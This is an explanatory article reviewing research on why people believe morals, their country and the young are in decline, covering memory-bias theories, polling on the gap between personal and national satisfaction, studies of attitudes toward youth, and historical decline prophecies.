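Values don't have to get worse for this to happen, because almost any move away from the standards a person grew up with will look like a decline. Alexander allows for exceptions. People in 1940 condemned adultery but some of them committed it, so if a religious revival had later ended affairs, someone with the standards of 1940 would have seen an improvement. But he claims that changes in values usually outweigh such improvements.

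The theory explains why every generation thinks the decline began in its own lifetime. It also fits *When America was ‘great,’ according to data*, a Washington Post analysis of YouGov polling from 2024, which found that people tend to think society was most moral when they were about 8 to 11. Study 5b could have missed a peak at that age, since its questions covered the year of birth and the age of 20 but nothing in between. However, people may also look back fondly on those years because adults are kind to children. Mastroianni considers this explanation incomplete, because people also see a decline after the age of 20.

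Alexander thought study 5b favoured his theory over BEAM. If people judge by the standards of their youth, they should also give lower ratings to the years long before their birth, because society had different values then too. He pointed out that respondents rated people 40 years before their birth slightly lower (5.05) than people 20 years before it (5.14). But that difference was not significant, and the replication found no difference. He can still reply that few people know how moral standards changed in the decades before they were born.

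The standards theory has more difficulty explaining the result of the Prisoner's Dilemma test described earlier, in which people were paid to guess how cooperation had changed and wrongly guessed that it had fallen. Cooperating in that game meant the same thing in 2017 as it did in 1956, so a change in moral standards can't make cooperation seem rarer. Participants might have based their guesses on a general belief that morals had declined, formed by judging other things, but they still drew a false conclusion about a specific behaviour.

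The wording of the rating studies makes Alexander's theory harder to rule out. One of the four words rated was "good", which can include chastity, patriotism or going to church for respondents brought up to think so. Asking about each word separately would show whether ratings for "good" fall further than ratings for "honest".

### Mistaking changes in oneself for changes in the world

In *Unrecognized Changes in the Self Contribute to Exaggerated Judgments of External Decline*, Eibach, Libby and Ehrlinger (2012) argue that people often mistake a change in themselves, such as becoming a parent, for a change in the world. Axios reports that parents tend to say the world has become more dangerous, and usually date the change to around the birth of their first child. Eibach attributes this to new parents having to watch for risks they could previously ignore. A busy road they used to cross without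 thinking now seems like a threat, though the traffic is the same.

If becoming a parent made people think that others had become less kind, parents should see more moral decline than people without children. The evidence is inconsistent. In study 5a, people without children saw more decline, in study 5b there was no detectable difference, and in the replication parents saw slightly more. But parenthood might make people notice danger without making them think that others are unkind, and it is only one of the ways in which people change. For example, a man who starts work in a complaints department may decide that customers are getting ruder because he now meets more of the rude ones.

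### Telling the explanations apart

Several of the main findings fit more than one theory.

| Finding | BEAM | Standards learned in youth |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings fall during the respondent's lifetime | Predicted | Predicted |
| Ratings are level before birth | Predicted, though not that they are so high | Not predicted, unless people know little about earlier values |
| Long-standing acquaintances seem to improve | Predicted if people judge by total feeling, but not by a simple count | A smaller decline predicted if friends share one's values, but no improvement |
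| People wrongly guess that laboratory cooperation fell | Predicted if people guess from a general impression of others | Hard to explain |

Following the same people for several decades would better distinguish between the two theories. Suppose Alexander is right, and everyone rates the present at 5 when they are 20 and lowers the rating by 0.02 a year as society moves away from their standards. At 70 they would rate the present at 4. The national average would still be flat, because young people with newer standards keep replacing the old. A 70-year-old would also still rate the year they turned 20 at 5, because their standards haven't changed and their memory is accurate.

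BEAM predicts the reverse. Each person's rating of the present should stay about the same as they age, while their rating of any particular year should rise as that year recedes. Researchers could test the first prediction now by tracking each generation's answers in the long-running surveys. If Alexander is right, every generation should rate the present worse as it ages. But people may become more or less forgiving with age for other reasons, so the best evidence would come from asking the same people to rate the same year twice, decades apart.

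A laboratory experiment would be quicker. Participants could read daily reports from an invented town where the customs and the mix of kind and unkind acts never change. They would rate the townspeople after the first week, then rate that same week again several months later. BEAM predicts that the later rating will be higher, at least for participants who read mostly bad reports. The standards theory predicts no difference, because the customs have stayed the same. Other participants could read about a town where the customs change but people remain equally kind. The standards theory predicts that these participants would see a decline even with the early reports in front of them.

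### Talking with a model from 1930

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) changed what people believed about the past by having them chat with Talkie, an AI language model trained only on English texts published before 1930. The study had 240 participants in the United States and Britain, including a control group that used GPT-5.5, a modern model. After chatting, participants predicted how their model would judge four situations, such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support her. They had up to three attempts at each, with feedback.

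Before and after the session, participants rated how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The perceived change is the rating for today minus the rating for 100 years ago, so a negative number means decline. It went from −0.80 to +0.07 among Talkie users and from −0.61 to −0.54 among GPT-5.5 users. Nearly all of the shift among Talkie users came from their rating of people 100 years ago, which fell from 5.49 to 4.66.

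Although the average was near zero, 41% of Talkie's users still said, when asked directly, that people today value these qualities less than people did 100 years ago, down from 61%. The result was also weaker for behaviour than for values. Beliefs about behaviour are closer to what Mastroianni and Gilbert studied. When participants separately rated how well people lived up to their own values, the perceived change went from −1.05 to −0.23 with Talkie and from −0.86 to −0.65 with GPT-5.5, so some perceived decline remained.

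Yakura and colleagues consider their findings broadly consistent with BEAM, but note that participants had no memories of 1930 to distort. The experiment does support the idea that people base their favourable opinions of the distant past on very little information, since a session of about 22 minutes changed those opinions. This fits the high ratings that respondents in study 5b gave to years before their birth.

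The results also fit the idea that people judge the past by their own standards. The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve situations, which included contraception, interracial marriage and the physical punishment of children. Talkie called hitting a misbehaving child "justifiable". Participants often went on to ask it about women's rights, race and homosexuality. They then gave people of that time lower ratings for valuing kindness and honesty, although they had mostly learned that those people disagreed with them about sex, race and punishment. If they had spent the session discussing how neighbours helped one another, their ratings of the past might have gone up.

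Talkie is also an imperfect guide to what people thought in 1930. The texts it was trained on overrepresent educated people and those with access to publishers. The researchers compared its positions on eight subjects with the oldest Gallup polls on those subjects, and five matched.

The comparison between the groups doesn't isolate the effect of the 1930 cut-off either, because the models differed in other ways. Talkie is smaller and less capable than GPT-5.5 and writes in a different style. Its users also knew they were talking to a model from the past, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Talkie's users lowered their ratings of people 20 years ago by more than the control group did, although the model's training data didn't cover that period. Yakura and colleagues suggest that participants who had lowered their ratings of the 1930s adjusted their ratings of the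 years in between to match. Talkie's developers have released a model with the same design and training budget but trained on modern web pages, which would allow a fairer comparison. Participants gave their final ratings within minutes of the conversation, so it is unknown whether they would have given the same answers a month later.

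## Content with one's own life, gloomy about the country

Many people who think their country is doing badly also say their own lives are going well. The optimism gap is the difference between people's favourable view of their own lives and their poor view of society. The Pew Research Center used the phrase in *The Optimism Gap Grows* (1997), but it is best known from the American writer David Whitman's book *The optimism gap* (1998), which argued that the decline Americans saw in their country was a myth. Whitman also thought the gap made people complacent and explained why popular reforms, such as fixing schools, were so hard to pass. Parents who believe that only other people's schools are failing have little reason to accept changes at their own.

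The gap between how people rate their own lives and how they rate the country concerns only the present, so it does not by itself show that anyone believes in decline. But dissatisfaction with the country and belief in its decline are both common. The Pew Research Center's *Most Americans think the country’s best days are behind us* reports that 69% of Americans were dissatisfied with the country in January 2026, and that 59% had said a month earlier that its best years were in the past.

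### How wide the gap is

Since 1979 Gallup has asked Americans whether they are satisfied with the way things are going in their personal lives and in the country. Gallup's *Satisfaction With Personal Life* reports that 78% were satisfied with their personal lives in January 2026. Only about a third were satisfied with the country that month, according to Brookings' *Historic polarization and historic lows in satisfaction with government, quality of life*. By November satisfaction with the country had fallen to 18%, according to Brenan's *U.S. Satisfaction Drops to 18% as Republicans' Mood Sours* (2026).

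In Gallup's *Exploring Americans' Satisfaction With Their Personal Lives*, Frank Newport combined Americans' answers from January 2024 about their own lives and the country. About two-thirds were satisfied with their own lives but not with the country, 16% were satisfied with both, and 15% with neither. Almost nobody was satisfied with the country but dissatisfied with their own life.

The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), a yearly survey by the American central bank, covers people's own finances, their local economy and the national one.

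| Share giving a favourable answer | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Own finances ("doing okay" or "living comfortably") | 75% | 73% |
| Local economy ("good" or "excellent") | 63% | 45% |
| National economy ("good" or "excellent") | 50% | 26% |

The gap between how people rated their own finances and how they rated the national economy grew from 25 points to 47, although their ratings of their own finances hardly changed. The size of the gap in any one year is less informative, because the two questions use different answer scales. Someone who is "doing okay" might call an economy in similar shape "only fair", which counts as unfavourable. The local and national questions use the same scale, and in 2025 people rated their local economy 19 points higher than the national one.

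Parents make a similar distinction about schools. In August 2026, 66% of American parents with children at school were satisfied with their own child's education, but only 32% were satisfied with the country's schools, according to Gallup's *Satisfaction With K-12 Education Hits New Low*.

People also judge changes over time this way. In the 1980s the journalist Nicholas Lemann tracked down people who appeared in photographs from the 1940s. Almost all told him their own lives had improved since then, but most thought American life as a whole had gotten worse, according to Patheos' *Why We're So Pessimistic* (2011), an excerpt from the book *Upside*.

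China is the exception to this gloom among the nations Patheos compares, with only 9% of people dissatisfied with the country's direction. China's economy had been growing fast for decades, though some respondents may also have been wary of criticising the country to a pollster. Americans may be unusually harsh on their own country, as their answers in Pew's 25-country survey on morals also suggest.

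### Why people rate the country lower

Newport's main explanation, which Easterbrook also gives in an essay for Brookings, is that people know their own lives from experience but learn about the country from the news, which is mostly bad. One commentator told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people who rate the nation's schools are judging 98,999 schools they have never set foot in.

If this is right, experience should affect how people judge things close to home, and the Federal Reserve's survey provides some evidence that it does. Between 2024 and 2025, favourable ratings of the local economy rose by 6 points outside metropolitan areas and fell by 3 points inside them. Over the same year, the share of people who said higher prices had left them worse off dropped sharply outside metropolitan areas and only slightly inside them. But local ratings have also fallen by 18 points since 2019,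 nearly as much as national ones, while people's own finances have held up. People seem to judge their local economy partly by what they see and partly by what they hear about the country.

Good experiences with one part of a system also have surprisingly little effect on people's opinion of the whole system. Most parents are happy with their own child's school, but in 2026 they rated the nation's schools no higher than adults in general did, at 32%.

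People may also flatter themselves and those close to them. Whitman's subtitle calls this the "I'm OK, they're not" syndrome. It would fit study 5a, in which respondents thought that people they had long known had become kinder but that people in general had not. However, there is no obvious reason for Americans to have become much more self-flattering since 2019, so this can't easily explain why the gap about money nearly doubled.

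Partisanship explains much of the change in national ratings. Gallup's *Record Surge in Republican Satisfaction With State of Nation* reports that between January and February 2025, when Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president, satisfaction with the country rose from 10% to 68% among Republicans and fell from 32% to 5% among Democrats. Saad and Hogenboom-Jones found a similar pattern in *Democrats Have Historically Dim View of National Conditions*, which averaged 30 ratings of specific matters such as crime, healthcare and the economy. The average share of Republicans giving favourable answers rose from 35% under Biden to 54% in the first year of Trump's second term, while the share of Democrats fell from 45% to 27%.

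Partisanship can explain at most part of the gap. One party is always out of power, which gives many people a reason to be dissatisfied, but the president's supporters are often gloomy too. Only 39% of Republicans were satisfied with the country after their party's losses in the November 2026 elections, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Satisfaction Drops to 18% as Republicans’ Mood Sours* (2026).

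The law professor Gregory Mitchell and the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people whether American society had improved or got worse in various ways. The Wall Street Journal's *Pessimism Is the One Thing Americans Can Agree On* reports that young and old, conservatives and liberals, and people who did and didn't follow a lot of news all showed the same pattern. If heavy news consumption or party loyalty were the main cause of pessimism, those groups should have differed.

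This result seems to conflict with the very large party differences Gallup finds, but Gallup asks a different question. People are more likely to judge the president when asked about "the way things are going" than when asked whether a particular problem has got worse. The result also doesn't rule out the news as a cause, since people who avoid the news still hear about it from others. And Mitchell and Tetlock studied beliefs about society, so their result can't show how much people flatter themselves.

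### Whether both answers can be right

The nation's education is the education that each child gets. If two-thirds of parents are satisfied with their own child's education, and are right to be, then about two-thirds of children are getting a satisfactory education. Anyone who thinks that most children are getting an unsatisfactory one must be wrong, unless many of those parents are wrong about their own child.

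Gallup's figures don't quite prove such a mistake, because Gallup doesn't ask about most children's education. In 2026, 32% of parents were dissatisfied with their own child's education, and someone who thinks a country shouldn't fail a third of its children can reasonably be dissatisfied with its schools. Pollsters could test for a mistake by asking people to guess what share of parents are satisfied and comparing the guesses with the real share.

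The argument also depends on counting everyone once. Suppose a town has ten good doctors with 1,500 patients each and ten bad doctors with 500 each. Three-quarters of patients have a good doctor, even though half the doctors are bad. The argument also assumes that people agree on what is good. One parent may choose a strict school and another a relaxed one, each pleased with their own choice and appalled by the other's.

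Judgments of change are even harder to add up. Lemann's interviewees had had forty years to get promoted and pay off their houses, so most of them would probably be better off even if the country weren't. In principle, everyone's life can improve while the average gets worse. Suppose that in 1980 half of all workers are young and earn $20,000, and the other half are old and earn $40,000, for an average of $30,000. By 2000 the old workers have retired. After inflation, the young workers of 1980 now earn $36,000, and a new generation, equal in number, earns $18,000. Everyone who worked in both years earns much more, but the average has fallen to $27,000.

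The argument fails completely for goods that people share. People cannot rate their own household's climate or national debt, so there are no private ratings to add up. If a government borrows to keep taxes low, people may feel comfortable partly because the debt is growing. Political conflict can also worsen without much harm to anyone's private life. Newport notes that Americans rate their own member of Congress more highly than Congress as a whole. Both ratings could be fair, because members who each do what their voters want may be unable to agree with one another.

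Americans often think of shared goods when they consider what is wrong with the country. When Gallup asked for the most important national problem in February 2025, the most common answer was the government, at 27%. But in November 2026, 20% named inflation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Satisfaction With Country's Direction Falls to 18% in Gallup Poll* (2026), and people experience inflation whenever they shop.

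### Whether people are too positive about themselves

When people's answers about their own lives and about the country do conflict, either can be wrong. People are usually wrong about national crime, as the police and victim figures show. But they may also exaggerate how well they are doing, perhaps because they don't want to admit to an interviewer, or to themselves, that their lives have gone badly. Parents have a further reason to approve of their child's school if they chose it, and most have little idea how its pupils compare with those elsewhere.

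People's spending suggests that they mostly believe what they say about their own finances. Axios' *Personal finance-economy sentiment gap widens* (2026) suggests that Americans may have kept spending, even as other measures of their mood hit record lows, because they rate their own finances better than the national economy. If they thought both were equally bad, they would probably have cut back.

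Even so, people who say they are "doing okay" can have fairly precarious finances. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 73% of adults said they were doing okay or living comfortably, but only 63% said they would pay an unexpected $400 expense entirely with cash, savings, or a credit card that they would pay off at the next statement. At least 10% of adults were therefore in the first group but not the second, though some of them might have had the money and preferred to spread the cost.

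People also perceived some decline that the steady 73% doesn't show. When they compared their finances with a year earlier, 28% said they were worse off and 23% said they were better off. They were still less gloomy about their own finances than about the economy.

Small differences in wording can make a question about people's own lives sound like one about the country. Brookings reports that in January 2026, 80% of Democrats were satisfied with their personal lives and 3% with the way things were going in the country. Their satisfaction with the "overall quality of life" was 42%. Brookings treats this as a judgment of people's own lives, but Saad and Hogenboom-Jones list it among national concerns. Respondents may also have been unsure whether they were rating their own lives or life in the country.

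### When people's own lives get worse too

Personal satisfaction changes much less than national satisfaction. Between 1979 and early 2024, the share of Americans who told Gallup they were satisfied with their own lives varied by 17 percentage points. The share satisfied with the way things were going in the country varied by 64 points, from 71% in February 1999 to 7% in October 2008, during the financial crisis. An unusual fall in personal satisfaction is therefore a better sign of real hardship than another fall in national satisfaction.

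Even a severe recession may barely change the share of people who say they are satisfied with their lives. Between December 2007 and December 2008, that share fell only from 84% to 80% among Americans, but the share who were "very satisfied" fell from 59% to 47%. Many people had evidently become less happy with their lives but still called themselves satisfied.

The "very satisfied" share has since fallen further, from a peak of 65% in January 2020 to a record low of 43% in January 2026. Economic trouble is probably part of the reason, but so is politics. Gallup's *New Low in U.S. 'Very Satisfied' With Personal Life* reports that between January 2020 and January 2025 the share fell by 43 points among Republicans and by only 5 among Democrats. Hardship alone is unlikely to have affected the two parties so differently. A year later, with Trump in office, the share was 12 points lower among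 Democrats than among Republicans, so party loyalty now seems to affect how people rate their private lives as well.

Parents have also become less satisfied with both their own child's education and the nation's. In 2023, 76% were satisfied with their own child's education and 41% with the nation's, according to Gallup's *K-12 Education Satisfaction in U.S. Ties Record Low*. The figures were 74% and 39% in 2025 (EdSurge, 2025), and 66% and 32% in 2026. The gap stayed at 34 or 35 points. News about other people's schools can't easily explain why parents became less satisfied with their own child's education, so schools may really have got worse. But Gallup interviewed only 233 parents in 2026, with a margin of error of 8 points, so the latest drop could be chance.

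The evidence of hardship is stronger for young adults, because their answers match what has happened to them. Witters (2026), in *Life Ratings of Young Adults Down 20 Points Since 2010*, reports a 20-point fall in the share of Americans under 30 who rate their lives highly enough to count as "thriving". The Federal Reserve found that 63% of adults under 30 were at least doing okay financially in 2025, down 3 points in a year. Fifteen percent were out of work at least partly because they couldn't find a job, up from 13% in 2024, and 49% lived with a parent, up from 37% in 2019. The national figure for people's own finances did not change between 2024 and 2025, partly because adults aged 45 to 59 were doing better. People's satisfaction with their own lives can therefore hold steady across a country while life gets worse for one group.

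## Complaints about the young

Older people have long complained that the young are ruder, lazier and worse educated than they themselves were at that age. Protzko and Schooler (2019), in *Kids these days*, use the term "kids these days effect" for the tendency to see today's young as deficient, especially in traits in which one excels. These complaints are often easier to check than complaints about everyone's morals, because schools and psychologists have given children the same tests for decades.

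### The historical record

The best-known evidence that complaints about the young are ancient is a quotation, falsely attributed to Socrates, saying that children love luxury, have bad manners and prefer chatter to exercise. O'Toole (2009), in *Socrates misattribution*, traced the words to Kenneth Freeman, whose Cambridge dissertation on Greek schools was published as a book in 1907. Freeman was summarising ancient writers' complaints about the young in his own words. According to Quote Investigator (2010), an American educator quoted the passage with proper credit in 1911, a magazine reprinted it under the educator's name in 1921, and the Oakland Tribune attributed it to Socrates in 1922. The New York Times attributed it to Plato in 2008 and later printed a correction.

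People usually quote these lines to show that such complaints are groundless, but Freeman thought the complaints had some basis. He doubted that earlier Athenians had been as moral as conservatives claimed. Even so, he believed that children's manners really had changed in Athens in the late fifth century BC, and he saw a similar change among English children in the late nineteenth century.

Some ancient complaints are genuine, though most are less straightforward than the false one. In a comedy by Aristophanes, a character praises the days when boys walked to their music lesson through the snow without coats and never giggled at meals. The character is a caricature of a conservative and loses the debate, so the speech is poor evidence of what Aristophanes believed.

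In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates describes fathers who fear their sons and teachers who flatter their pupils. The passage is part of an account of how a democracy with too much freedom turns into a tyranny. Suzanne (1999) points out in *Plato about youth and the excess of freedom* that Plato was criticising the whole society, not only the young. In the same passage, even the horses and donkeys are so free that they bump into people in the street.

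In *The Odes and Carmen Saeculare of Horace*, the Roman poet Horace describes each generation, including his own, as worse than the last. He makes fun of this way of thinking in *Ars Poetica*, where he advises playwrights on how to portray people of different ages. The old man he describes, a type Roman audiences evidently already knew, complains, praises the years when he was a boy, and scolds the young.

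The London preacher Barnes declared in *The vvise-mans forecast against the evill time*, a sermon printed in 1624, that youth were "never more saucy, yea never more savagely saucy". A note in the margin supports this with a line about idle youth from John Chrysostom, a bishop who had died more than 1,200 years earlier. Barnes may have been describing young people he saw in London, but he was also repeating something he had read.

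A collection like this proves that people in several periods complained about the young, but it can't show how common the complaint was, because whoever assembles it is looking for complaints. Suppose a hundred remarks about the young survive from each century, and a collector picks one complaint per century. The collection would look the same whether five of the hundred remarks were complaints or ninety-five. Someone looking for praise of the young can find that too. In Homer's *Iliad*, the warrior Sthenelus boasts that his generation is far better than their fathers, since it captured Thebes with fewer troops, although his friend Diomedes tells him to be quiet.

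Protzko and Schooler argue from the historical record that the perceived decline is largely an illusion, since young people are very unlikely to have been getting steadily worse for 2,500 years. But manners can get worse for thirty years and then recover, so some of the complaints could have been right at the time.

### Who complains about what

Protzko and Schooler tested whether people criticize the young most in areas where the critics themselves do well. Their first three studies, with a total of 3,458 American participants, each compared a belief about children with one of the participants' own traits.

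| Participants | Trait of the participant | Belief about children today | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,824 | Authoritarianism | How much they respect their elders | Less than before |
| 134 | Vocabulary | How intelligent they are | No change |
| 1,500 | Recognising authors' names | How much they enjoy reading | Less than before |

The researchers measured how well read people were with a list of 16 real authors and 4 made-up names. In each study, people who scored higher on the trait saw more decline in the matching quality. Authoritarian people, who believe strongly in obedience to authority, were especially likely to say that children had become less respectful. But authoritarianism did not predict what people thought about children's intelligence, and political conservatism did not predict what they thought about reading. Both probably would have if people were simply pessimistic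 about the young in general.

These relationships are fairly weak. The correlation between being well read and thinking that children enjoy reading less was about 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The result for intelligence was barely significant and came from only 134 people. Authoritarianism is also an odd example of a trait in which someone "excels". Someone can demand obedience from children without having been an obedient child, and may just have stricter standards.

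People saw no overall fall in intelligence, which shows that they don't condemn the young in every respect. The researchers excluded anyone who had heard of the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century, so the respondents were not just repeating that fact.

### Two mechanisms

The first mechanism Protzko and Schooler propose is that people who excel at something notice when others don't. Under this explanation, keen readers are more likely than non-readers to notice how little other people read. This should apply to adults as well as children, and in the fourth study, well-read people were also more likely to say that adults enjoy reading less than they used to.

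The second mechanism explains why earlier children seem better. People can't remember in detail how much the children around them liked reading thirty years ago, so they fill the gap with their own present traits. A woman who loves books now assumes that she always did, and that her classmates did too. Today's children then seem worse to her because she is comparing them with a past generation that she has partly made up.

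Another possible explanation is that keen readers had bookish friends as children and remember them correctly. To test this, the researchers asked participants how much they enjoyed reading now, how much they had enjoyed it as children, and how much their childhood friends had enjoyed it. If this explanation were right, participants who really were well read should have remembered their friends as more bookish. Instead, once the researchers allowed for how much participants said they enjoyed reading, the well-read remembered their friends as enjoying it less. Participants who said they enjoyed reading now tended to remember their friends as enjoying it more.

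This is decent evidence that people's present tastes affect their memories, but nobody had a record of what the friends were like. A love of reading often begins in childhood and lasts, so some of these memories may have been accurate.

### The false-feedback experiment

In the fifth study, Protzko and Schooler tried to change people's opinion of children by changing how well-read those people thought they were themselves. Another 1,500 adults took the test of authors' names. The researchers then told a random half that they were among the best-read 15% of the population and the other half that they were among the worst-read 15%, regardless of their real scores. If people project their present selves onto the past, those told they were poorly read should remember less reading in their childhood and therefore judge today's children less harshly.

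The feedback changed how much people said they enjoyed reading, and slightly changed how much they remembered enjoying it as children. It had no detectable effect on how much they remembered their friends enjoying it. This is a difficulty for the theory, because people would need memories of children other than themselves to form a belief about a whole generation.

The feedback also had no detectable direct effect on what people thought of today's children. The study did find an indirect effect, which researchers calculate by multiplying the strengths of the links in a chain. The chain ran from the feedback to people's view of themselves, then to their memory of childhood, and then to their opinion of children today. The product was −0.009 in standardised units, while the relationship between being well read and seeing a decline was 0.227 in similar units, about 25 times as large. Protzko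 and Schooler acknowledge that the effects were small and that other mechanisms must be at work.

The order of the questions weakens the result further. According to the paper, participants gave their opinion of today's children before they answered questions about their own childhood. The supposed cause was therefore measured after its effect, and people who had just said that children no longer enjoy reading might have adjusted their account of their own childhood to match. The result is consistent with the memory explanation but adds little evidence for it.

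### Age and bad traits

*Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* (Protzko and Schooler, 2022), a follow-up with 2,764 American adults, covered many more qualities. In the first of its two studies, older people judged the young more harshly than younger people did on all ten qualities, including work ethic, morality and the ability to save money, although the difference for intelligence could have been chance. For work ethic, each extra year of age was associated with 0.019 points more perceived decline on a scale from −3 to 3. At that rate, a 70-year-old would rate the decline about three-quarters of a point greater than a 30-year-old would.

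Older people may be harsher because their memories of childhood have become rosier, or because they meet fewer young people. Protzko and Schooler also suggest that people become less narcissistic as they age and mistake this for a rise in narcissism among the young. But respondents had to make a comparison with "when you were a child", so older people were also judging change over a longer period, as they were in Mastroianni and Gilbert's birth-year study.

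The second study covered bad traits. According to the theory, someone who is not at all entitled should imagine that children used to be the same, and so find today's children entitled by comparison. The study tested impulsiveness, psychopathic tendencies, manipulativeness, narcissism and entitlement. For all five, the less of the trait people had, the more they thought it had spread among children. The relationship was strongest for psychopathic tendencies (−0.35) and weakest for entitlement (−0.11).

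Even the most narcissistic people thought, at most, that children today were about as narcissistic as before. If people only projected themselves onto the past, this group should have thought that children had become less narcissistic. Protzko and Schooler suggest that people flatter themselves, so a narcissist projects a milder version of their own character onto the past. Narcissists may instead just be less bothered by narcissism. The study did not measure memory, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

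### The marshmallow test

Some people complain that phones and instant entertainment have ruined young people's self-control. Psychologists can check this against an unusually long series of measurements from the marshmallow test, which Walter Mischel developed at Stanford University in the 1960s. A young child can have one treat now or two after waiting alone for the experimenter to come back, and the score is how long the child waits.

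Carlson, Shoda and colleagues (2018), in *Cohort effects in children's delay of gratification*, compared 840 American children aged 3 to 5 who took the test in the late 1960s, the 1980s or the 2000s. The test lasted up to ten minutes, and the children of the 2000s waited on average two minutes longer than those of the 1960s and one minute longer than those of the 1980s. Character Lab's *Kids today* gives the averages as under five minutes in the 1960s and over seven in the 2000s. According to Medical Xpress' *Can the kids wait?* (2018), 72% of the American adults the researchers surveyed expected children today to give in sooner.

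Protzko (2020), in *Kids These Days!*, gathered results from fifty years of marshmallow tests and also found that children had become better at delaying gratification, by about a fifth of a standard deviation per decade. Before analysing the data, he polled 260 experts in cognitive development, and he reports that 84% thought children were getting worse or had not changed. That figure overstates the experts' pessimism. According to Jarrett (2017), in *Children of today are better at delaying gratification than previous generations*, just over 50% expected a decline, 20% expected no change, 16% expected an improvement, and the rest said there would be too little data to tell. The 84% seems to count everyone who did not predict an improvement, including those who declined to guess.

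The experts had reason to worry about the data. By Jarrett's count, Protzko's collection has 16 studies from the 2010s but only a handful from before 1980 and none from the 1980s, so the starting level depends on very few experiments. Wash Park Prophet's *The marshmallow effect over time* (2017), a blog post, argues that the trend is flat without three studies from 1968 to 1971. Jarrett reports that the rise was still significant without two outlying studies, so the result depends on which studies are excluded. Carlson and colleagues' data give the rise a little support, because the children in their study also improved between the 1980s and the 2000s, long after the disputed early tests. But all their samples came from fairly well-off families, and they caution that other children may have changed differently.

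It is also unclear what a longer wait means. A marshmallow may be less exciting to a child who has sweets every day. Carlson suggests that preschools have played a part, because attendance among American 3- and 4-year-olds rose from about 16% in 1968 to more than half in 2000. Attendance can't fully explain the difference in her own study, since the Stanford children of the 1960s were at preschool too, but what preschools teach has also changed. Mischel, one of the co-authors, warned that the results don't show how well children resist the new temptations of everyday life, which is what most people who complain about phones have in mind. The most recent group of children in the study took the test in the 2000s, when few of them could have owned a tablet or a smartphone.

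Psychologists once thought that the test revealed a lot about a child's future. In *Delay of gratification and adult outcomes*, Sperber, Vandell and colleagues (2024) followed 702 people who had taken it at the age of four and a half, and found that their results did not strongly predict their achievement, health or behaviour at 26. Longer waiting times therefore don't guarantee that a generation will turn out well. The tests are still evidence against the belief that young children's patience collapsed over those fifty years, since neither analysis found a decline.

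### When the complaint is right

The well-read adults who told Protzko and Schooler that children no longer enjoy reading were probably right. In the National Assessment of Educational Progress, an American federal testing programme, the share of 13-year-olds who said they read for fun almost every day fell from 35% in 1984 to 27% in 2012, 17% in 2020 and 14% in 2023. In Britain, the National Literacy Trust's yearly survey found that 51% of children aged 8 to 18 enjoyed reading in their free time in 2005, and 33% in 2025. Children may not count some of what they read on screens, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large fall.

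If reading really has declined, the keen readers in Protzko and Schooler's study may have seen more of a decline than other people simply because they were better informed about a subject they care about. Protzko and Schooler allow for this possibility. The memory mechanism they propose could still contribute, because a person can reach a true conclusion partly through a false memory.

Their claim that American intelligence was still rising in 2019 also looks less secure. Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023) analysed the scores of nearly 400,000 American adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for verbal reasoning, number series and visual patterns, but rose for mentally rotating shapes. The participants were volunteers, so the type of person taking the test may have changed. Norway has better data, because the army tested nearly every young man. Bratsberg and Rogeberg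 (2018) found that scores rose for men born up to about 1975 and then fell. Scores also fell from older to younger brothers, so a change in which families were having children can't explain the decline. Something about how Norwegians grew up must have changed, such as their schooling or how they spent their free time, but the study could not identify the cause.

Adolescents' mental health has worsened as well, at least compared with the early 2010s. In a national survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the share of American high-school students who reported lasting sadness or hopelessness rose from 28% in 2011 to 42% in 2021. In 2023 it was 40% overall and 53% among girls. Being unhappy is not a fault, so this is a different kind of decline from the one Barnes preached about.

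Researchers disagree about the cause. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are mainly responsible, because they replaced play and time with friends just as the figures began to climb. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in the journal *Nature* that studies have mostly found small or mixed associations, and that unhappy teenagers may use social media more. Part of the rise in recorded cases may also come from doctors asking about mental health more often. But better screening can't explain the rise in the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24, from 6.8 per 100,000 in 2007 to 10.7 in 2018. A person can therefore doubt Haidt's explanation and still accept that adolescents are worse off.

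Whether a complaint about the young is true can also depend on which earlier generation they are compared with. In the federal tests, the average reading score of American 13-year-olds was 255 in 1971, 263 in 2012 and 256 in 2023. Their average mathematics score rose from 266 in 1973 to 285 in 2012, then fell to 271 in 2023. Part of the recent fall came before the pandemic closed schools, and the weakest pupils lost the most. Judging by the reading scores, a woman who was 13 in 2012 would be right to say that children today read less well than her generation did at that age, but her grandfather, who was 13 in 1971, would be wrong to say the same of his.

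## Predictions of the decline of civilizations

Some historians, philosophers and scientists have gone beyond complaining about the present and predicted disasters for a whole country or civilization, such as famine, dictatorship or defeat by a rival. Many of these predictions are vague, but a few are specific enough to compare with what happened.

### Golden ages, cycles and degeneration

Writers have imagined decline mainly as the loss of a golden age, as a stage in a recurring cycle, or as a decay in human beings themselves. The golden age is the oldest of these ideas. Around 700 BC the Greek poet Hesiod described a golden race of people who lived without toil, followed by worse ones down to the iron race of his own time. Colavito points out in *Hesiod's Ages of Man and the Theory of Decline* that this decline is uneven, since a race of noble heroes comes just before the iron one. Hesiod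 also predicted that Zeus would destroy the iron race once babies were born with grey hair, but he gave no date.

The Roman historian Livy, whom Mastroianni and Gilbert quote at the start of their paper, wrote that Roman morals had first sunk and then collapsed. He had lived through years of civil war, so he had real troubles in mind, but the empire kept growing until about AD 117, a century after his death. Experimental History's *The end is nigh and here's why* quotes much older Egyptian laments, including one from about 4,000 years ago that kindness had vanished. One of these texts, the *Prophecy of Neferty*, foretells chaos and then a king who will end it. Many Egyptologists think a scribe wrote it to flatter that king after he had taken power.

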